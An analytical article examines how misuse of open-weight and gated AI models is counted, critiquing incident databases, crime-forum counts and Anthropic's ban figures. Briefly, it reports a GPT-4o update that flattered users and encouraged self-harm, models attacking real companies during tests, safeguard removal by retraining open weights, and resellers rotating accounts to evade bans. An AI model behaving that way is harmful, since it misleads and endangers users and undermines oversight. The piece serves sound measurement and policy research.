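# Comparing the misuse of open and gated AI models: denominators and selection effects

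## What is being compared, and what would a misuse rate be?

People use AI models through several routes, called distribution channels. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained parameters that turn inputs into outputs, anyone can download, run and modify. A gated model is one that people can use only through a service, such as a chatbot, an app or an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model). The service's operator keeps the weights on its own servers and can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts.

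Arguments over whether people misuse open or gated models more tend to rely on two claims that seem to conflict: that open-weight models are riskier because nobody can monitor their use, and that most recorded misuse involves gated models.

Even developers of open-weight models accept much of the worry about oversight. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases its GLM models as open weights. They concede that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that open weights "enable unique forms of unmonitorable misuse".

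The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, gives the fullest official statement. Both open and gated models can have safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests. With open weights, a user can undo that training with further training, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do so, and the report focuses on the highly motivated few. It also notes that attackers still get past AI systems' safeguards at a high rate, and that there is still little systematic data on how common AI-enabled scams, fraud and intimate-image abuse are. The report therefore supports a claim about what developers can see and prevent, but it gives no measured misuse rate for either kind of model.

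The claim about recorded cases rests on public collections of incidents and on companies' own announcements. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, lists OpenAI's bans of accounts over scams, fake job applications and disinformation as *OpenAI Cracks Down on Malicious AI-Driven Influence Operations* (2025). Among the ten developers that appear most often in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI leads with 14 percent, far short of "most", and Meta follows with 10 percent. The tracker covers incidents of every kind and sorts them by developer rather than by channel (Meta runs gated services and also releases weights), and the developer is unknown for almost half of them. In at least one field the pattern is reversed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common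 tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Still, both claims could be true. A service that logs requests records misuse automatically, whereas misuse on a home computer goes unrecorded unless someone else notices the result. The lack of oversight of open models would therefore skew recorded cases toward gated models even if people misused open models just as often or more often. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* includes an example from early 2025, when OpenAI reportedly uncovered a Chinese surveillance system that monitored anti-state speech on Western social media. Investigators believed the system ran on Meta's open-weight Llama, but it came to light because one of its developers allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the code. The database lists the case among incidents that implicate OpenAI models.

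### The channels and who controls each

"Open" and "gated" are too coarse for counting misuse, because several common arrangements mix the two. A record of misuse depends on who stands between the user and the model, and what that party can do.

| Channel | Who can log requests | Who can refuse them | Who can close accounts | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the user's own machines | Only the user | Nobody else; the user can train refusals away | No accounts exist | Nobody; a download site can remove only its own copy |
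| Downloaded weights on rented cloud machines | The user | Nobody else, short of ending the rental | The cloud company | Nobody |
| Open weights behind a third party's API | The host | The host | The host | The host, from its own service |
| The developer's own API or chatbot | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| An app on top of a gated model | The app's operator and the developer | Both | The operator closes a user's account, the developer closes the app's | Both |
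| An app on top of downloaded weights | The app's operator, if requests pass through its servers | The operator | The operator; an app store can remove the whole app | The operator, from the app |

Developers most clearly lose control of a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, which OpenAI could not recall. Hosting sites can delist a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but not a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere.

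Outsiders can observe some use of open-weight models. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces this use leaves: download counts, uploaders' statements about which model they modified, example images that users upload, and watermarks in some outputs. Users can falsify many of these signals, and the signals disappear once a model moves to private forums. Outsiders can also search for misuse directly. According to the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found thousands of open models that criminals exploit for phishing, scams and more serious misuse.

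The cost of hardware leads some people to use open-weight models through companies that can oversee that use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the graphics processors for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at a minimum of $200,000, while small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal computer. Someone who can't afford the hardware for a large model can rent machines through an account with a cloud company or pay a host per token (a unit of text). A host that serves open weights through an API has the same powers over its customers as OpenAI has over its own, but the developer of the weights has none of these powers.

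One model can belong in several rows of the table. Tse and colleagues recount that Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened API access, then published the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the company can guard its own hosted service, but that those protections don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. A figure for "misuse of GLM-5.3" would combine misuse across all these channels. Not every host watches for misuse, and Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market to offer attackers API access to open models.

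Apps add a second layer of accounts. An operator that resells access to a gated model holds one account with the developer but may have thousands of customers. The developer sees the requests but may not know who typed them, and closing the operator's account cuts off every customer, including the honest ones. A developer may also fail to notice misuse that is in its logs. The spam tool AkiraBot, which the AI Incident Database lists under *unknown malicious actors*, wrote its messages through OpenAI's API and successfully spammed at least 80,000 websites. OpenAI said it disabled the tool's key after researchers at SentinelLabs reported it. Solaiman and colleagues describe people using deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on an image model, to make non-consensual intimate imagery, some of it by and against minors.

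### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose. "Forbidden" is the difficult part of this definition because the rules differ by channel and country.

The lowest bar for misuse is a breach of the terms of service. Gated services all have such terms, but open-weight models may not. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models, compares their licenses in the lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the MIT license and Qwen and gpt-oss use Apache 2.0, which let people use the models as they like, while Llama, Muse and MiniMax M3 have acceptable-use policies. A fraudster who writes phishing emails on a private copy of DeepSeek therefore breaks no usage policy, but would break one by doing the same on a company's chatbot. If misuse means breaching the terms, private use of DeepSeek has a misuse rate of zero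 by definition.

Criminal law sets a higher bar, which varies by jurisdiction. Making a fake nude of an adult without consent is a crime in England and Wales, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. US federal law, as Mai and colleagues explain, covers distributing such an image but not making it, and state laws vary. Cartoon images of child abuse are also illegal in England and Wales, whereas the US Supreme Court has held that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. In Minnesota, legality can also depend on how the user reaches the model. The state forbids the owner of a website or program to let users "nudify" photos of identifiable people, but it exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so a count of offenses under that law would be skewed toward one-click apps.

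Most public databases count incidents, which don't always involve misuse. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analyzed 499 publicly reported incidents and traced most of them to the way people used the system, but the rest had other causes. For example, the AI Incident Database includes the Korean chatbot Luda, which reportedly made offensive remarks about minority groups, although no one had set out to misuse it.

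The numerator is the number of misuse cases, which depends on all this and on what counts as one case. AkiraBot could count as one case, for one tool, or as 80,000, one for each site. A gated service can also count every request it refused, though a refused request may have harmed nobody, and a private copy has no equivalent log. The denominator is the amount of use the cases are divided by, measured in accounts, requests, tokens, downloads or installs. Most people who ask for a misuse rate want to know the base rate, which is the true share of use that is misuse, or of users who misuse the model.

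### From misuse to a record of misuse

Three quantities fix how many cases end up on record in a channel:

recorded misuse = amount of use × base rate × detection probability

A highway produces more speeding tickets than a country lane partly because more cars drive on it. Similarly, a popular chatbot will collect more misuse cases than an obscure one because it is used more, even if its users are no more likely to misuse it.

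Drivers may also behave differently on the two roads. If one driver in five speeds on the lane and one in fifty on the highway, the lane has the higher base rate, even if the police write few tickets there. For AI models, the base rate has to be in the same unit as the amount of use. A share of accounts is different from a share of requests, since one bad account can send one request or a million.

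Detection probability is the chance that a case of misuse is recorded, which requires someone to notice it, classify it as misuse and write it down. If one channel is monitored and the other isn't, the unmonitored one will appear to have less misuse. Detection probability also depends on whose records are used. In a case from AI Incident Database's *chatbot developers*, OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged a user's chats about gun violence, and the company reviewed them and banned the account but did not contact the Canadian police until after an attack. Until then, the case was in OpenAI's records but not in the public count. Comparing channels also requires attribution, because a recorded scam can't be counted for either channel unless someone can tell which model wrote it and how the scammer reached that model.

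Dividing both sides of the identity by the amount of use gives what a published misuse rate really measures:

recorded misuse ÷ amount of use = base rate × detection probability

A good denominator corrects for how popular a channel is, but not for how closely it is monitored. Two channels with the same published misuse rate can therefore have very different underlying rates, and readers cannot tell from the published rate alone whether a channel has more misuse or is monitored more closely.

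The identity counts only true cases, so a provider's record is inflated if it includes innocent users banned on suspicion. The three quantities can also affect one another, which the identity does not show. Saxe argues that logging kept many attackers away from gated frontier models, because a discovered attack would expose their methods and targets to defenders. If Saxe is right, closer monitoring raises the detection probability but also lowers the base rate, because some of the people it would have caught go elsewhere.

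### Four questions, four numbers

People often have to use a count of recorded cases to answer four different questions. An example helps distinguish them. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* describes how one hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gated models from Anthropic and OpenAI, to break into at least 14 companies.

The total number of misuse cases in a channel is the amount of use times the base rate, and it matters to a police force planning its workload. The hacker adds either one case or 14 to the gated total, depending on the unit of counting. The hacker's case is almost no evidence about the number of cases per unit of use unless we also know how much legitimate work the same models did in the same months. A large channel can easily have more cases in total than a small one but fewer per unit of use.

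Case counts don't measure how much harm each case does. Breaching fourteen companies does more harm than sending one spam message, and a channel with few cases may have the worst ones. Total harm is the true number of cases multiplied by the average harm per case. The average for recorded cases may be too high, because people are more likely to notice large harms than small ones.

Policy decisions usually depend on what would change if a channel were closed. If Anthropic and OpenAI had shut this hacker out, the 14 companies might have been safe, or the hacker might have switched to open weights or done the work by hand. A count of past cases can't show which would have happened. The harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible is usually called marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

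In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a gated model with strong hacking abilities, and some commentators warned of disaster if it fell into the wrong hands. That autumn, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to his earlier argument that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was "little public evidence that much has changed". This inference is reasonable for harms that victims notice whatever tool the attacker used, such as a hospital or a power grid going down, but much weaker for quiet intrusions and for attacks in which nobody can identify the model. After a month of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but wrote that he was nervous about it.

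## What do incident databases and crime-forum counts show?

People without access to company logs usually compare misuse across channels by counting either the incidents a database lists for each developer or product, or the mentions of each model on crime forums. Both counts depend on publicity as well as misuse, and neither reliably shows which channel people used.

### How a case enters a database

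Most published counts start from the AI Incident Database, a hand-edited collection of press reports. A case usually gets in when a journalist writes about a harm, somebody submits the article, and an editor accepts it as an incident and records who was involved. Cases drop out at every step. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, almost all through articles in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, says that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A scam that involves ChatGPT is therefore more likely to be included than the same scam run on an obscure derivative of a Chinese open-weight model.

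When a company publishes its own findings of misuse, journalists can easily report them. Two entries on the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page exist because Anthropic announced what it had found. One covers an April 2025 report on several misuses of its model Claude, including a network of social media bots, a recruitment fraud and a novice's malware. The other covers a Chinese state-linked group that used the company's coding tool against roughly 30 targets. Private copies of Llama generate no such reports, which raises the count for gated models relative to open ones. The April entry also groups at least four unrelated operations under one incident number, which lowers the gated count, though probably by less.

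Editors then fill in separate fields for the developer, the deployer, the parties harmed and the systems implicated, and the ranking depends on which field one counts. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) ranked deployers, with Tesla first at 39 incidents and Facebook second at 36, while OpenAI had 20, or 3 percent. OpenAI comes first in MIT's later ranking of developers.

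Counting by product is even harder because the AI Incident Database lists Claude under several labels. Its *Claude* page displays no misuse, only three accidents during security tests, in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies, and a dispute over song lyrics. The April 2025 misuse report is under "Claude AI models", and other entries use "Anthropic Claude" or "Claude 3".

Dates are unreliable too. The database assigned the numbers 1153 to 1253 between August and October 2025, but some of those events had surfaced late or had waited to be processed (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). A jump in the count from one quarter to the next can therefore reflect the editors' backlog.

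The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to collect news, and an AI system writes the explanation for each label. One entry classes a lawsuit and settlement over teenagers' mental health on Meta's social media platforms as an AI incident because the platforms use AI to recommend content. The case does not involve anyone misusing a Meta model, although "incident" may still be a fair word for it.

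MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents as a baseline. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models' agreement with the labels the experts settled on after discussion was at least as high. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that counts of "severe" cases depend heavily on who rates them.

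Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), a team that includes people from both the database and the MIT tracker, warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw incident counts, like recorded misuse, depend on reporting and the amount of use as well as on the underlying rate. They also show how much the total depends on whether entries or cases are counted. They searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025, which covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases must come from a few entries that each describe many people.

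Mengesha and colleagues treat a database count as a hard lower bound on the true number of harms. The bound holds for each channel separately, but it doesn't limit the ratio between channels. If a database lists 50 gated cases and 10 open ones, the true totals could be 60 gated and 600 open. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection on the failures of AI agents, explicitly warns that none of its counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a vendor is.

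### What the percentages are shares of

According to MIT's *Alleged Developers*, its figures of 14 percent for OpenAI and 10 percent for Meta are shares of the incidents since 2015 whose developer is one of the ten most frequently reported. This excludes incidents involving other developers, so OpenAI's share of all incidents can't be higher than 14 percent and is probably lower.

MIT doesn't specify whether "unknown" counts as one of the ten, but it probably does. If all ten were named companies, the eight below Meta would have to make up the remaining 76 percent. None could exceed Meta's 10 percent, so they would average 9.5 percent. Such a flat distribution is hard to believe, given that the ranking of deployers falls from 39 incidents to 12 within seven places. If "unknown" is one of the ten and makes up about half the pool, the percentages are plausible. OpenAI then accounts for roughly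 28 percent of the incidents in the pool that have a named developer, which is twice the headline figure but still far from a majority.

Meta's 10 percent share is a poor guide to misuse of its open-weight models. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, points out that Meta is implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram. The scammers may have made their fake video with any company's model. Counting Meta's share as "open" therefore inflates open models' share of misuse because of Meta's advertising and social media business.

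The newest counts by product cover 2025. The news site TechRound reports that Cybernews, a cybersecurity outlet, reviewed all 346 incidents the database logged that year. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of them, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. All four are gated services, but no tool was named in most of the incidents. Depending on the denominator, ChatGPT's share is 10 percent of all incidents or about half of those involving one of the four products (35 of 68, assuming no overlap). The 35 include a copyright dispute in a German court.

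The study of 499 generative AI incidents by Li and colleagues gives a better idea of how much of this material is misuse. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a similar hand-reviewed collection, and kept the incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers coded each incident for the type of output, the people harmed, the kind of harm and the failures behind it. They found malicious use in 198 incidents, or 40 percent. Malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, video or audio, whereas text systems often failed by producing false information. Since chatbots are the products people name most, a chatbot's share of incidents probably overstates its share of misuse.

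Li and colleagues did not record whether the model in each of their 198 cases was open or gated, so the cases can't be divided that way. They do note that where they knew which tool had produced fake nudes, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. They also caution that their data overrepresent sensational subjects such as deepfakes and miss uses that people conceal.

### What the unattributed cases allow

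The missing names can be handled without guessing. Let *a* be the share of cases that somebody has tied to open weights, and *u* the share that nobody has tied to any channel. If none of the unattributed cases involved open weights, the true share is *a*. If all of them did, it is *a* + *u*. So, provided that each case involves one channel and the existing labels are right:

*a* ≤ true open-weight share ≤ *a* + *u*

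Statisticians call this partial identification and associate it with the economist Charles Manski. Unlike a margin of error, the range narrows only with better attribution, not with more data of the same quality. A database with ten times as many incidents and the same proportion of unknowns gives the same range.

The formula also shows when we can prove that one channel has most of the cases. We can prove it for open weights only if *a* is above one half, and for gated models only if *a* + *u* is below one half. If at least half of the cases are unattributed, we can't prove either, however unevenly the attributed cases are split.

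The Cybernews figures fail this test because no tool is named in most of the 346 incidents. The four gated products (ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini) are named in at most 68, leaving at least 278, or 80 percent, without any of these names. Cybernews's published figures include no count for open-weight models, so *a* could be zero. On those figures alone, the open-weight share could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, or up to 90 percent if Grok, Claude and Gemini are named only in the 35 incidents where ChatGPT is also named.

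MIT's figures come closer to an answer, but only with generous assumptions. If *u* is about one half and every named developer's incidents involved gated models, the open-weight share lies between zero and about 50 percent, so gated models account for at least about half of incidents. Counting Meta's 10 percent as open-weight shifts the range to between 10 and about 60 percent, so gated models may not have a majority. The actual range is wider because other named developers, including OpenAI, also release weights, and the tracker doesn't sort incidents by channel.

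The unknown cases may not divide between open and gated models in the same way as the known ones, because the tool is easier to identify in some incidents than in others. A person who complains about a chatbot's advice knows which chatbot it was, but the victim of a cloned voice has only a recording. Deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 incidents in 2025, and MIT attributes around half of all recently reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. If nobody identified the tools behind those 179 deepfakes, the open-weight share could vary by 52 percentage points depending on how many were made with open models. The fake nudes that Li and colleagues could trace suggest that such images tend to come from open models. Voice scams may be different, because commercial voice-cloning services are gated.

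The analysis so far covers only cases already in a database. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) also applies Manski's method to unreported incidents, and the range widens as the unreported share grows. If a fraction *r* of all cases never reaches the database, the open-weight share of all cases can be as low as (1 − *r*) × *a* and as high as (1 − *r*) × (*a* + *u*) + *r*. If *a* is 10 percent, *u* is 50 percent and half of all cases are missing, which is surely too low an estimate, the range runs from 5 to 80 percent.

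### Model names on crime forums

Forum counts appear to avoid the problem of missing names because they count mentions of model names. The best-known figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found that forum users in 2025 mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more than any other model. Taken literally, that is six and a half times as often as the runner-up. The open-weight families DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral were also in the top ten, and WormGPT, a brand of chatbot sold to criminals, came last.

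In the original report, CrowdStrike's analysts concluded that the high number of ChatGPT mentions mainly reflected its general popularity. The forum users included people who weren't criminals, and many users compared other models with ChatGPT or used "ChatGPT" to mean any language model. Mentions rose when a company released a new version, when users had opinions about its performance and when a service went down. Grok's biggest jump in mentions came after it produced racist and antisemitic content.

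The figure lost some of these qualifications as it spread. On its page promoting the report, CrowdStrike says only that ChatGPT "was mentioned in criminal forums 550% more than any other model". Cyber Daily's *CrowdStrike says cyber criminals are rapidly adopting AI for cyber crime* (2026) calls the forums "dark web hacking forums", but keeps the explanation about outages and new versions.

Several of these effects inflate the count for gated models. When people call every language model "ChatGPT", discussion of OpenAI's rivals, including open-weight models, is counted as discussion of ChatGPT. Only hosted services have outages, so models run on people's own computers never prompt a day of complaints about one. CrowdStrike describes DeepSeek as a self-hosted model, but people can also use it through DeepSeek's own chatbot, and a mention of the name alone doesn't show which they meant.

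More fundamentally, people can mention a model without using it or succeeding with it. Before any harm occurs, someone has to try the model, get useful output and successfully carry out the crime. A post complaining that a chatbot refused to help counts as much as a post reporting that it helped, and a fraudster who is happy with a private model has little reason to tell anybody. Forum counts can therefore show what people talk about, but not how often crimes involve a given model, let alone how often the model made a difference.

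*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) shows how much forum counts depend on the search terms. It searched Dread, a dark-web forum, for 32 AI-related expressions and found 109 matches for WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar names. The paper treats these matches as evidence that purpose-built criminal tools have a measurable presence, which is a fair conclusion about presence alone. But some of its AI terms had matches as early as April 2018, because people were already discussing machine learning and statistics. Its categories also mix open and gated models, with the open image model Stable Diffusion in the same group as OpenAI's gated DALL-E.

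Reading the posts is more informative than counting names. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on an archive of more than 100 million posts from the cybercrime underground to examine how people there were adopting AI. They found that most adoption was of mainstream, legitimate products rather than tools made for crime, and that the role of "Dark AI" as a hacking teacher was overstated. They also saw encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting harm. Low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had.

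This is better evidence about use than a tally of mentions, but it still doesn't settle the comparison between open and gated models. Mainstream products include open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, so "mainstream" doesn't mean "gated". Hughes and colleagues also exclude state hackers and serious organized criminals, who may have more reason and ability to run models privately.

### When the label is wrong

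The range from *a* to *a* + *u* assumes that the attributed cases are labeled correctly. If a share *e* of all cases is mislabeled, the range can widen by up to *e* at each end. Labels may be wrong because sellers of criminal AI services have reasons to mislead people about what they sell, and because investigators see only part of what an attacker does.

The clearest example is Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised on underground forums as a custom-built, "self-hosted" AI for writing malware and phishing messages. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Google's gated model Gemini. Counting it as a privately run model, as advertised, would therefore overstate the misuse of open models relative to gated ones. The service's open-source components that Google names are interfaces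 and software for connecting tools to a model, not open-weight models, so a criminal service described as "open source" may not use open weights.

Google's investigators conclude more broadly that attackers struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. They may well be right, and Hughes and colleagues found something similar. But Google could expose Xanthorox and disable its accounts because the service used Google's products. A rival service that ran entirely on downloaded weights would not appear in Google's account records. A list of exposed services will therefore overrepresent those that secretly depend on gated models.

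The name WormGPT is ambiguous because it has been used for more than one tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the original to July 2023. It was reportedly built on GPT-J 6B, an open model, and its creator claimed to have trained it further on data about malware. He closed the project after heavy media coverage, but others took over the brand. The sellers of WormGPT 4, who began advertising in September 2025, will not say whether it is their own modified model or a way around a mainstream model's safeguards. The makers of KawaiiGPT, a free competitor, insist that theirs is custom-built, but Unit 42 leaves open whether that is true.

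Counting every WormGPT case as open because the 2023 original was pushes up the count for open models, while treating all the later versions as disguised commercial chatbots does the same for gated ones. A version's cases belong in *u* unless someone establishes which model it ran on. Technical evidence can be good evidence of the brand without identifying the underlying model. For example, CrowdStrike linked two ransomware families, FunkLocker and RALord, to WormGPT because they shared encryption flaws specific to its templates.

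Attribution is easiest when malware contacts a model over the internet. The Russian group Fancy Bear used malware called Lamehug in a campaign likely aimed at Ukrainian government bodies. CrowdStrike could name the model behind it because the malware sent its prompts to a Qwen model through the hosting site Hugging Face. Google similarly identified Honestcue, which called Gemini's API. Malware that an attacker writes in advance with a private model need not contain any such call, so hosted models are easier to detect, whether or not their weights are open. A simple count of "open" cases can also mislead. Qwen's weights are open, but the attackers using Lamehug reached the model through a host.

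Finally, some operations have no single right label. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example. CrowdStrike found that the criminal group Punk Spider used scripts generated by Gemini in some attacks and scripts that probably came from DeepSeek in others.

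Suppose ten operations each use one gated model and one open-weight model run privately. The gated provider detects and announces all ten, and a database lists that provider as the developer. The record then shows ten gated cases and no open ones, even though every operation used both. The Llama-based surveillance system that the AI Incident Database files under OpenAI's models is a real example. Listing every model that investigators can identify would reduce the bias toward gated models but not remove it, because a provider can see only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. The gated and open shares could also then add up to more than 100 percent, so a low gated share would no longer imply a high open one.

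## What do providers' ban and report figures measure?

Companies that run gated models publish figures from their own records that are far larger than those in any incident database. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while the AI Incident Database logged 346 incidents in all of 2025. Downloaded weights have no accounts to close, so a comparison of bans would attribute all misuse to gated models. The number of bans is a poor measure of misuse even for a single gated service.

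### Anthropic's ban totals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The figures below come from its Transparency Hub updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated by division.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
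|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. If bans tracked misuse, misuse of Claude would have fallen 37 percent in early 2025 and then risen more than sixteenfold within a year. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump on the page where it reports the figures, and several explanations don't require a change in how often people misuse the model.

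One is that the total mixes violations of different rules. In its two 2025 updates, Anthropic named only its Usage Policy, the list of forbidden uses, as grounds for a ban. Since January 2026 it has also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. A programmer in Shanghai who gets around the regional block to fix a bug can therefore count the same as a fraudster. The new wording may only describe what Anthropic was already doing, so it is hard to say how much of the jump it explains. But the company was paying attention to regions at the time. In September 2025 it announced new restrictions in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), because companies from restricted regions kept reaching its services through subsidiaries abroad. (The page's units can change too: Anthropic used to count the CSAM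 it reported to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, in pieces of content and now counts reports.)

The 11.4 million figure spread in China in October 2026, during a wave of complaints about bans. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, notes that Anthropic published no full breakdown of reasons. It guesses, reasonably, that many of the bans hit black-market accounts or followed from checks on users' regions. It also relays a complaint that Anthropic closed an account 15 minutes after registration, before its owner had sent any messages. If the complaint is accurate, that ban can't have been a response to anything the person asked Claude to do.

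The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people were using them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude in places where it isn't available. These services spread their customers' requests over networks of fraudulent accounts and replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

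Because resellers replace banned accounts, faster detection can raise the number of bans without any rise in misuse. Suppose a reseller needs 20,000 working accounts at all times. If Anthropic takes a month to find each one, it bans 120,000 accounts in half a year. Cutting that time to a week raises the total to 520,000, even though the reseller's customers could be sending the same requests. At the faster pace, 22 resellers of this size would be enough to produce all 11.4 million bans.

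Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts on its service, so outsiders can't calculate the share it bans. Revenue gives a rough idea of how quickly use was growing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), which draws on the company's filing to go public, revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it averaged $8.1 billion a quarter, about six times as much. Revenue is only a crude substitute for the number of accounts, because free users generate none and a few large customers can generate a lot. Still, growth in use could explain much of the rise in bans.

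The filing also contains a rare figure with a denominator. Customers that Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This share is not a misuse rate, because it includes what those customers paid for legitimate requests, and because a customer can break commercial terms without harming anybody outside Anthropic. It also weights customers by how much they spend. The company warns that stricter enforcement may reduce future revenue, which suggests that some of these customers were still paying and would not appear in a count of bans.

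Appeals are the only published check on whether the bans were right. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled to 10.6 percent in early 2026. A low success rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct, so it does not establish what 新智元 infers from it, that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one guilty one.

The figures put only loose limits on the number of wrongful bans. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4 percent of all bans in the period, which is roughly a minimum, assuming that Anthropic was right to overturn them. If the share of all bans that were wrongful matched the share of appeals that succeeded, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since honest users have more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of spare accounts. But some honest users give up, and reviewers may reject appeals they should have accepted.

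It is also unclear why the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have become more careless about bans or more lenient about appeals, or it may have issued more bans on grounds that are easy to disprove, such as a wrong guess about where a user lives. Appeals can reveal mistaken bans, but not misuse that Anthropic failed to catch.

### From 832 accounts to a headline

The totals don't show what the users did, but a study from Anthropic gives much more detail about hackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The most common specific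 use was developing malware, which 560 of the accounts (67.3 percent) had done with Claude's help.

Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because their records were detailed enough to match to the catalog. This is sensible for studying methods, but it creates a selection effect. An attacker who spends weeks breaking into a network leaves more to match than someone Anthropic bans after one request for a phishing email, so the sample probably contains too many persistent and ambitious attackers. The median account used 16 techniques, and 80 percent of the attackers misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both figures may partly reflect whose activity was easy to document.

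Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives the figure as 560 of the 832 accounts studied and explains that those 832 are a subset of the accounts banned. The cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph then reported that about 67 percent of banned accounts had prepared cyberattacks. It left out that Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for cyber misuse and had selected them for their detailed records. It also replaced writing malware with the broader category of preparing cyberattacks, perhaps because the summary mentions malware as an example of preparation.

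The missing denominator is at least 1.45 million, the number of accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025, which falls entirely within the study period. The 832 accounts in the sample are therefore fewer than one in 1,700 of those banned during the study. If the headline were literally true, nearly a million of the accounts banned in those six months would have been used to prepare cyberattacks. The study documents 560 malware developers over a whole year. The real number is probably higher, because the sample leaves out cases with thin records, but nothing in the study suggests that it is anywhere near a million.

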